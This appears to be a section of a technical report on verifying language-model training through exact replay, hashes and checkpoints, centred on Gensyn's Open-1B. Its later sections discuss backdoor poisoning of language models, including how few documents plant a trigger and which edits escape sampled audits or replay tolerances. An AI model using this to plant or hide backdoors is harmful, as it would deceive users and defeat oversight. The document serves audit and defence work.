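Hashes save a lot of storage. Open-1B has 2 bytes of weights and 8 bytes of averages for each parameter, so a full state takes about 16 gigabytes. Saving that state at every step would take about 1,300 terabytes. Gensyn instead published a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes about 13 terabytes. The hashes add almost nothing to that.

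Open-1B's saved weights are also exact, unlike those in Pythia's ordinary download files. Its optimizer calculates each update in 32-bit numbers but rounds the new weights to BF16 before the next step, so a 16-bit file contains exactly the weights that the next step used.

### Auditing one step

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 50,037. The procedure is:

1. Get the full state after step 50,036.
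2. Rebuild the batch of 1,152 windows from the published data.
3. Process the 24 windows that belonged to the first GPU, in six rounds, and add up the gradients. Repeat this for the other 47 GPUs.
4. Combine the 48 results in the same order as the cluster did.
5. Scale the gradients down if their overall size exceeds 1, then update the weights and averages.
6. Hash the result and compare it with the published hash for step 50,037.

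The program keeps running totals and moves those it isn't using to disk, so it doesn't need to hold all 48 sets of gradients in memory.

The first item is the hardest, since the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 50,000. Donaghy and colleagues don't explain how an auditor should get from there to step 50,036. The obvious way is to replay the 36 steps in between and check each hash. To check one randomly chosen step, an auditor would have to replay about 50 steps on average.

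Auditors could avoid this by sharing states. Someone who had replayed training up to step 50,036 could send the result to the next auditor, who could check it against the published hash without trusting the sender. The sender would also have to include the gradients, because the hash covers them. Gensyn could supply missing states in the same way, and its original cluster could regenerate 100 of them in about 47 minutes.

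An auditor also needs the exact training code, because the written description is incomplete. Donaghy and colleagues say that the program skips five updates when the overall size of the gradients exceeds 5, and that this happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737. But they also report a size of 7.06 at step 247 with no skipped updates, probably because the rule didn't apply that early in training. An auditor who followed the description literally would skip updates there and get the wrong hash.

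### The work of checking the whole run

A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, or about 22 minutes of work for one GPU. An audit might be somewhat faster, because one GPU doesn't have to exchange gradients with others, and hashing took 6 of the 28 seconds. Gensyn's software processed 42,100 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs and no hashing. At the same speed per GPU, a step would take one GPU about 15 minutes.

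Checking the whole run would therefore take 21,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with 32,000 for the original training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $42,000 to $64,000. A single GPU would need two to four years. Exact replay makes an audit much more precise, but it still costs about as much as training the model again.

A client could verify a short cryptographic proof with much less computation than repeating the work would take. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. For a network with 125 million weights, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

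Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the audit among many people, each checking a few steps. Their audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary CPUs and Apple computers. A thousand people with an H100 each could check the whole run in about a day, but most volunteers would have slower machines. A step requires roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a computer that performs a trillion operations per second would need about 11 hours for one step and more than six weeks for the 100 steps between checkpoints.

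The number of steps people have audited so far is not publicly known. Donaghy and colleagues link to an audit app but give no count, and in mid-November 2026 Gensyn's homepage, *machines that predict the future*, did not list Open-1B among its recent news and research. The team's hash checks after restarts show only that the cluster could reproduce its own results, which is weaker evidence than an outsider's replay on different hardware.

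A partial audit can miss a change to the weights because each hash comparison tests only one step. If someone had altered them at step 30,000 and then continued training normally, every other step would pass.

Volunteers could also claim to have checked steps that they never checked, by copying the published hashes. One solution would be to ask for an additional hash that Gensyn hasn't published, such as a hash of the gradients from one machine. If two people audited the same step, their additional hashes should match. But auditing every step twice would at least double the total work.

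### Finding the source of a disagreement

A step that the developer reported honestly could still fail an audit because the auditor used the wrong software version, or because a hardware fault flipped a bit during the original training. An approximate replay usually wouldn't detect such a small fault, but a bit-for-bit replay would fail at that step every time.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a client who pays two companies to run the same training job and gets different results. A referee, who can be the client, works out where the mistake is and who made it, without repeating the training.

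Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each company hashes the training state every 400 steps. The hashes match at step 2,000 but differ at step 2,400. Both companies rerun those 400 steps, hashing every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes first diverge, hashing after each step. This identifies the first disputed step by repeating 420 steps, or about 5 percent of the job.

Next, the companies hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee looks for the first operation where the companies disagree. If they used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee repeats that one operation to see which company was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

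The method identifies the correct result if at least one company is honest, but the referee can accept a wrong result if both are dishonest. Gensyn and an auditor could take the place of the two companies in a dispute over Open-1B. They would already know which step was in dispute, so they would need to rerun only that step to get the hashes of its operations. Anyone with the same version of RepOps could then check the disputed calculation.

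### What exact reproducibility costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with standard PyTorch on the full cluster:

| Software | Tokens per second | Training time compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashes | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with hashes | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashes | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

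The reported slowdown is about fivefold compared with PyTorch, but this leaves out the hashing. Open-1B's training used 8-bit calculations and hashed every step, so 6.7 times is the more relevant figure. The run took 27.8 days, while standard software could have processed the same amount of text in about four. Part of the slowdown should be avoidable, because the program moved the state from the GPUs to the CPUs for hashing, and Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs in future.

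In other respects, the comparison favours RepOps. Slow connections between the machines slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a single machine, the 8-bit version of RepOps was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, and RepOps was 12.2 times slower when both used 16-bit numbers.

These figures are far worse than those for the original library. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps took only 67 percent longer than PyTorch to train a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 GPU, but both programs used 32-bit numbers. GPUs process 16-bit numbers much faster, and standard software takes better advantage of this, which probably explains much of the difference. The early version of RepOps also couldn't train one model across several GPUs.

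Gensyn chose 8-bit calculations to recover some of the lost speed, but doing so made the model worse. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 16-bit PyTorch model on the same data stream, and by the end of training its loss was about 0.2 nats lower than Open-1B's. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by about as much between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens.

The 8-bit format also made training less stable. In an earlier attempt, the gradients in the model's first block grew to more than a thousand times their normal size after about 2,000 steps. A common remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, but that would have required adding reproducible random numbers to the optimizer. The team instead recalculated the spacing of the 8-bit values from the current weights at every step.

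Open-1B averaged 50.1 across ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. OLMo had trained on ten times as much text, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reproducibility. But the reproducible software was also slower, which limited how much text it could process in a given time. Standard software could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens on the same GPUs in the time it took to train Open-1B.

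Srivastava and colleagues developed an alternative that slows training less. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision, rounds the results to 32 bits, and records some of the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. According to Arun and colleagues, training a model with 1.5 billion weights this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces 18 megabytes of records per step. Over a run as long as Open-1B's, the records would total about 1.5 terabytes. Arun and colleagues object that the method works only if hardware differences affect only the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. The method also can't take full advantage of the faster 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

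### What a matching hash proves

If every step passes, the auditors have shown that the declared data, code and starting weights produced the final model. If only one step passes, they have shown that the declared inputs produced that step's result. An exact match is much stronger evidence than an approximate replay, because changing a single document or weight would normally change the hash.

A bit-for-bit replay doesn't show that the training data is harmless. Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering that the collections' makers had done. If a harmful document was in one of the collections, the model could have learned from it and every hash would still match. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can't remove a model's biases, though it can help people identify exactly which text to examine.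 Auditors would also need to compare the documents with the original collections to see whether Gensyn added or changed any.

A more serious weakness is that RepOps is proprietary. An auditor who uses Gensyn's library to check Gensyn's model has to trust that the library does what the company says. In principle, it could contain a hidden instruction that changed the weights in the same way during training and every audit, so the hashes would still match.

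Someone else could best rule this out by writing the same operations independently and reproducing the published hashes. The fixed order and the rounding rules make this possible, but the new version would have to match every detail of the original. An easier test would be to replay a few steps with standard software, using the same 8-bit method, and look for differences too large to be rounding errors. This would reveal a large hidden change but could miss a small one.

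Auditors also depend on Gensyn to keep the right version of the library available. REE, Gensyn's tool for running finished models, also uses RepOps. According to Gensyn's developer documentation, an update changed the exact output of one normalization operation, so some older REE results may no longer pass verification with the current version. If auditors of Open-1B used a library with a change like that, a correctly computed training step could fail verification.

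Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote exact replay. *Verde*, its page about the earlier paper, describes a market in which anyone can sell computing power and explains that this requires a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. In December 2025, Gensyn announced a sale of digital tokens for its network and advertised "deterministic verification" as one of the network's features. The method has also attracted some academic interest. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won a best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Gensyn's commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss Open-1B, but an independent audit would be much more convincing than the company's own tests.

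The release covers only pretraining. If someone turned Open-1B into a chatbot, its full training could be replayed only if the later stages were reproducible too. Supervised fine-tuning could use much the same approach, but replaying reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate exactly the same text again. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.7 billion weights in which the program that generated text agreed bit for bit with the one that trained the model. This is progress on part of the problem, but auditing such a run on other hardware would also require both programs to give the same results on different types of processor.

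## How much room is left for an undetected edit

An auditor can miss an undeclared edit by never replaying the segment that contains it, or by replaying the segment and mistaking the difference for ordinary reproduction error. Placing checkpoints closer together doesn't make the auditor more likely to pick a single altered segment, but it does reduce the largest edit that could go unnoticed in one segment. Small edits in many segments could still add up to a large one.

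### The chance of replaying the right segment

Suppose a publisher altered one of a training run's m segments, and an auditor replays q of them, chosen at random. The auditor has a q/m chance of replaying the altered segment, and a lower chance of catching the edit if a replay might miss it. Biderman and colleagues saved a Pythia checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 143 main segments. An auditor who replays ten of them has at most a 7 percent chance of catching the edit.

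With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the same run would have 1,430 segments, and each would take a tenth as much computation to replay. The auditor could replay 100 of them with the same total computation, but that would still cover 7 percent of the run.

The odds are better if the publisher altered several segments. With 14 altered, the first replay has a 129 in 143 chance of landing on an honest segment, the second 128 in 142, and so on. Multiplying the ten chances gives 0.34, so the auditor would pick at least one altered segment 66 percent of the time. The same calculation gives these chances for other numbers of segments:

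| Segments replayed, of 143 | 1 altered | 5 altered | 14 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 31% | 66% |
| 27 | 19% | 65% | 95% |
| 72 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The auditor would have to replay 136 of the 143 segments to have a 95 percent chance of including a single altered one. For the largest Pythia model, which needs about 400 GPU-hours per segment, that would take about 54,000 GPU-hours, compared with 11,000 for 27 segments.

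Saving checkpoints more often improves the odds of finding an edit that lasts for many steps. If undeclared text ran through all 1,000 steps of one Pythia segment, it would affect ten segments of 100 steps. An auditor who replayed 100 of the 1,430 short segments at random would pick at least one of those ten 52 percent of the time. Replaying ten of the 143 original segments would take the same computation but include the edited one only 7 percent of the time. The shorter segments help only if the publisher provides a full state at the start of each one and a tenth of the edit is large enough to notice.

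A public release also lets many people share the work. If one Pythia segment had been altered, ten auditors who each replayed ten random segments would have a 52 percent chance of including it. If they agreed in advance to replay 100 different segments, the chance would rise to 70 percent. The publisher can't know how many people will eventually check. Choi and colleagues assume that a publisher will lie only if it expects, with high probability, to go undetected. Even a 7 percent risk of detection might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous publisher has much less to lose.

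While training runs, the software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a short fingerprint of the weights, optimizer state and batch for every update, and replays about 1 percent of individual updates, chosen at random. The replays would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one affected update if undeclared text affected 250 updates, but only a 1 percent chance if it affected one.

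The fingerprints also link each update to the next, which makes it hard for the trainer to swap in different weights between updates. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, Liu and Sharma measured at most 19 percent more training time and 11 percent more memory. That slowdown is far smaller than Open-1B's. In exchange, outsiders have to trust that the trainer hasn't tampered with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

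### How much could pass in total

If an auditor replays the segment containing an edit, the tolerance determines how large that edit can be and still pass. Auditors measure reproduction error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, so a shorter segment has a smaller allowance, but a run divided into shorter segments has more of them.

Suppose a run is divided into m equal segments, the weights move a distance D in each segment, and the tolerance is a fraction t of that distance. The largest edit that can pass in one segment is t × D. If someone made an edit of that size in every segment, always in the same direction, the edits would add up to m × t × D.

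The total depends on how D changes with segment length. If the weights always moved in the same direction, D would be proportional to the number of steps in a segment. With m segments, D would be proportional to N/m, and the total to m × t × N/m = t × N, which does not depend on m.

If the steps instead went in unrelated directions, D would grow with the square root of the number of steps. The total would then be proportional to m × t × √(N/m), or t × √(N × m), so it would rise as the publisher added checkpoints.

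The following illustration assumes a run of 100,000 steps, a tolerance of 5 percent, and weights that move a distance of 1 in 1,000 steps:

| Steps per segment | Segments | Proportional movement: one segment | Proportional movement: whole run | Square-root movement: one segment | Square-root movement: whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
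| 100 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.016 | 16 |

The allowance for a single segment shrinks in both cases, but the total allowance across segments never does. With square-root movement, the weights move a distance of only 10 over the whole run, so in the worst case the edits in the last row could together move them farther than training did.

Measurements suggest that real training is closer to the square-root case. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) measured how far the weights moved in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, which trained at a constant learning rate. Early in the run, 20,000 to 30,000 steps moved them only about five times as far as 1,000 steps. Later intervals of the same length moved them less than half as far as the early ones, because successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out.

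*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) found a similar pattern in the 410-million-weight Pythia model. The squared distance between a checkpoint and the final model was nearly proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. At a constant learning rate, the distance would therefore grow roughly with the square root of the number of remaining steps. This evidence is less direct because Ritch measured distance by comparing the operations that the layers perform, rather than by subtracting the weights.

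The illustration keeps the tolerance at 5 percent throughout, but an auditor could probably use a tighter tolerance for short segments, because rounding differences have less time to grow. In the square-root case, ten times as many checkpoints would reduce the total only if the tolerance fell by more than a factor of √10, from 5 percent to below about 1.6 percent. It is unknown whether it would fall that far in the middle of a large language model's training run.

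When Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier, the error in reproducing one step was about 0.001 of the distance between independently trained models. If an auditor accepted that much error at each of the 78,000 steps, the worst-case total would be 78 times that distance.

These totals are upper limits. A real series of edits would probably achieve much less, because ordinary rounding error would use up part of the tolerance and later training could undo some of the edits.

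An auditor who has replayed many segments can also check whether the errors share a direction. Suppose 100 replays each miss the published checkpoint by 0.05. The errors add up to a distance of about 0.5 (√100 × 0.05) if their directions are unrelated, as they probably would be for rounding errors, and 5 if they all point the same way. Choi and colleagues propose a procedure that compares each segment separately and doesn't include this check. The check could still miss edits that push in different directions, and a difference in hardware might produce a shared direction without any dishonesty.

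### Small edits can matter

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss a modest amount of undeclared text in a few segments, because it may not produce a visible spike in the movement plot and random replay will probably not include those segments. They therefore say the method can't yet detect backdoors or the use of copyrighted text. It also can't detect small changes to the weights, which could create backdoors too. They add that someone might combine several kinds of edit in ways they did not test.

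The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. In Wilam's measurements, 1,000 steps of pretraining moved a typical weight by 0.005 to 0.006, so a tolerance of 1 percent of that movement would be roughly 0.00005. The entire preference-training stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B could move a weight by only about 0.000055, and Ai2 ran that stage to change how the model answers. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that even a tight tolerance could allow a meaningful change in behaviour.

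A backdoor can also require very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of about 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent.

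Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed as the models and their datasets grew, so an auditor of a larger model has to find an edit of about the same small size in a much longer run. Before this result, it was reasonable to expect that a larger model would need proportionally more text, which would have made the edit easier to find.

The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues detected by replay was about 25 million tokens of code in one segment of their GPT-2 run, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents. If those documents were spread evenly across a Pythia run, each segment would contain fewer than two on average, or about 3,000 tokens out of 2.1 billion. An auditor would probably pick an altered segment, but replaying it on ordinary hardware would be very unlikely to reveal the change. If the documents were all in one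 segment, replaying that segment would be more likely to reveal them, but an auditor who replayed ten segments would have only a 7 percent chance of picking it.

Exact replay removes the first of these difficulties, which is one reason Donaghy and colleagues give for building Open-1B, but it doesn't change the sampling odds. Open-1B was trained for 80,957 steps. If one step had been altered, an auditor who checked 810 steps at random would have a 1 percent chance of picking it.

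### Whether later training removes an edit

An edit in the middle of a run affects the released model only if it survives the training that follows. Souly and colleagues tested this with the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, whose published weights and optimizer states let them resume training. Starting at step 142,000, they trained it on five batches that taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, then completed the run with 995 ordinary batches.

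The behaviour weakened slowly during those 995 steps but did not disappear. The finished model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were all within one percentage point of the unaltered model's, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

All 1,000 of these steps fall within Pythia's last segment. An auditor should therefore always replay that segment and choose only the others at random, since the effects of an edit there have the least time to fade. A replay might still miss an edit of five batches, which is 0.5 percent of the segment and a smaller share than in any of the additions that Choi and colleagues tested. But such unusual text might move the weights further than ordinary text would.

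The evidence is weaker for edits in the middle of a run. Souly and colleagues also altered the model at step 71,000 and continued with at least 1,700 steps of ordinary training. The behaviour again weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the altered text had been mixed with the rest. But the full run had nearly 70,000 steps left, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the behaviour would have remained at the end.

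Later training stages may remove a backdoor planted in pretraining, but auditors can't count on it. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive further fine-tuning. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different kind of behaviour, planted through 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with up to 4 billion weights. The models' general benchmark scores stayed normal.

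### Harmful text in the declared data

Replay and the memorization test both check the training against the declared data. If that data contains harmful text, an honest run will pass every check. The publisher may not know the text is there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies whether material that outsiders add to web pages can survive the crawling, extraction and filtering that turn the web into training data.

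*Gaperon* (2025) added two harmless kinds of poisoned data to the pretraining text of its English and French models so that researchers could study the effects. One kind taught the models to switch languages after certain sequences. The paper discloses the poisoning, so a replay on the full declared data should confirm its account, even though the finished models contain backdoors.

Publishing the data lets people search it for poisoned documents. If someone suspects a particular phrase, a program can find every document that contains it in a single pass. The search is much harder without a suspect phrase. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens. At that length, Pythia's training text would be about 180 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 700,000.

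The table below shows what an auditor could still miss in pretraining. Every row except the first assumes that the publisher also releases the data in training order.

| What the publisher releases | Large undeclared edits | Small undeclared edits | Harmful text in the declared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | Can pass, because outsiders have no training record to compare | Can pass | Can pass, and outsiders can't search the text |
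| Sparse checkpoints | Can pass if they leave no visible irregularity | Can pass | Can pass unless someone finds it in the text |
| Dense checkpoints without optimizer states | Harder to hide, though the memorization test misses added text | Can pass | Same as above |
| Dense full states, with approximate replay | Can pass in segments that nobody replays | Can pass anywhere if they stay within the tolerance | Same as above |
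| Full states and hashes, with exact replay | Can pass in steps that nobody replays | Can pass in steps that nobody replays | Same as above |

The later stages of training add further gaps, such as the unpublished samples from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

### What closely spaced checkpoints are good for

Dense checkpoints are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. Suppose a user discovers that the finished Pythia model behaves strangely after a certain phrase. An auditor can test the phrase on the checkpoint halfway through training. If the behaviour is already there, the auditor next tests the checkpoint a quarter of the way through, and if not, the one three quarters of the way through. Eight such tests are enough to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which the behaviour first appeared, provided that it then persisted. If it came and went, the auditor can test every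 checkpoint, which still requires no training.

The auditor then has to search 2.1 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, and replay one segment instead of 143. Checkpoints every 100 steps would cut the search to 210 million tokens and the largest model's replay from about 400 GPU-hours to 40. With only the final weights, the auditor could confirm the strange behaviour but could not tell when the model learned it.

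Having many checkpoints also makes mistakes easier to find, because outsiders can compare the files with each other. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models' internal representations develop, required a hash of every checkpoint file and rejected any model in which two training steps had the same weights. This rule exposed the duplicate files of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

A false history is harder to construct when it has to include many checkpoints. Ritch compared two Pythia runs with 410 million parameters that had the same starting point but were trained on different versions of the Pile. The distance between them was 0.38 by step 512 and 1.46 by step 4,000, close to the distance of about 1.57 between unrelated models. A secret switch from one run to another after that point would therefore leave a large jump between consecutive checkpoints, and any checkpoints invented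 to hide it would still have to pass the memorization test.

This protection is much weaker against a publisher who trained the model as described except for adding a few undeclared documents, because every checkpoint would be genuine, no matter how many the publisher released.

Outsiders would have stronger evidence if the publisher didn't control the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, ideally with a digital signature. A publisher would then have to produce a history that matched snapshots it had not chosen. The report rates the idea's feasibility as medium and estimates it would take one to five years to develop.
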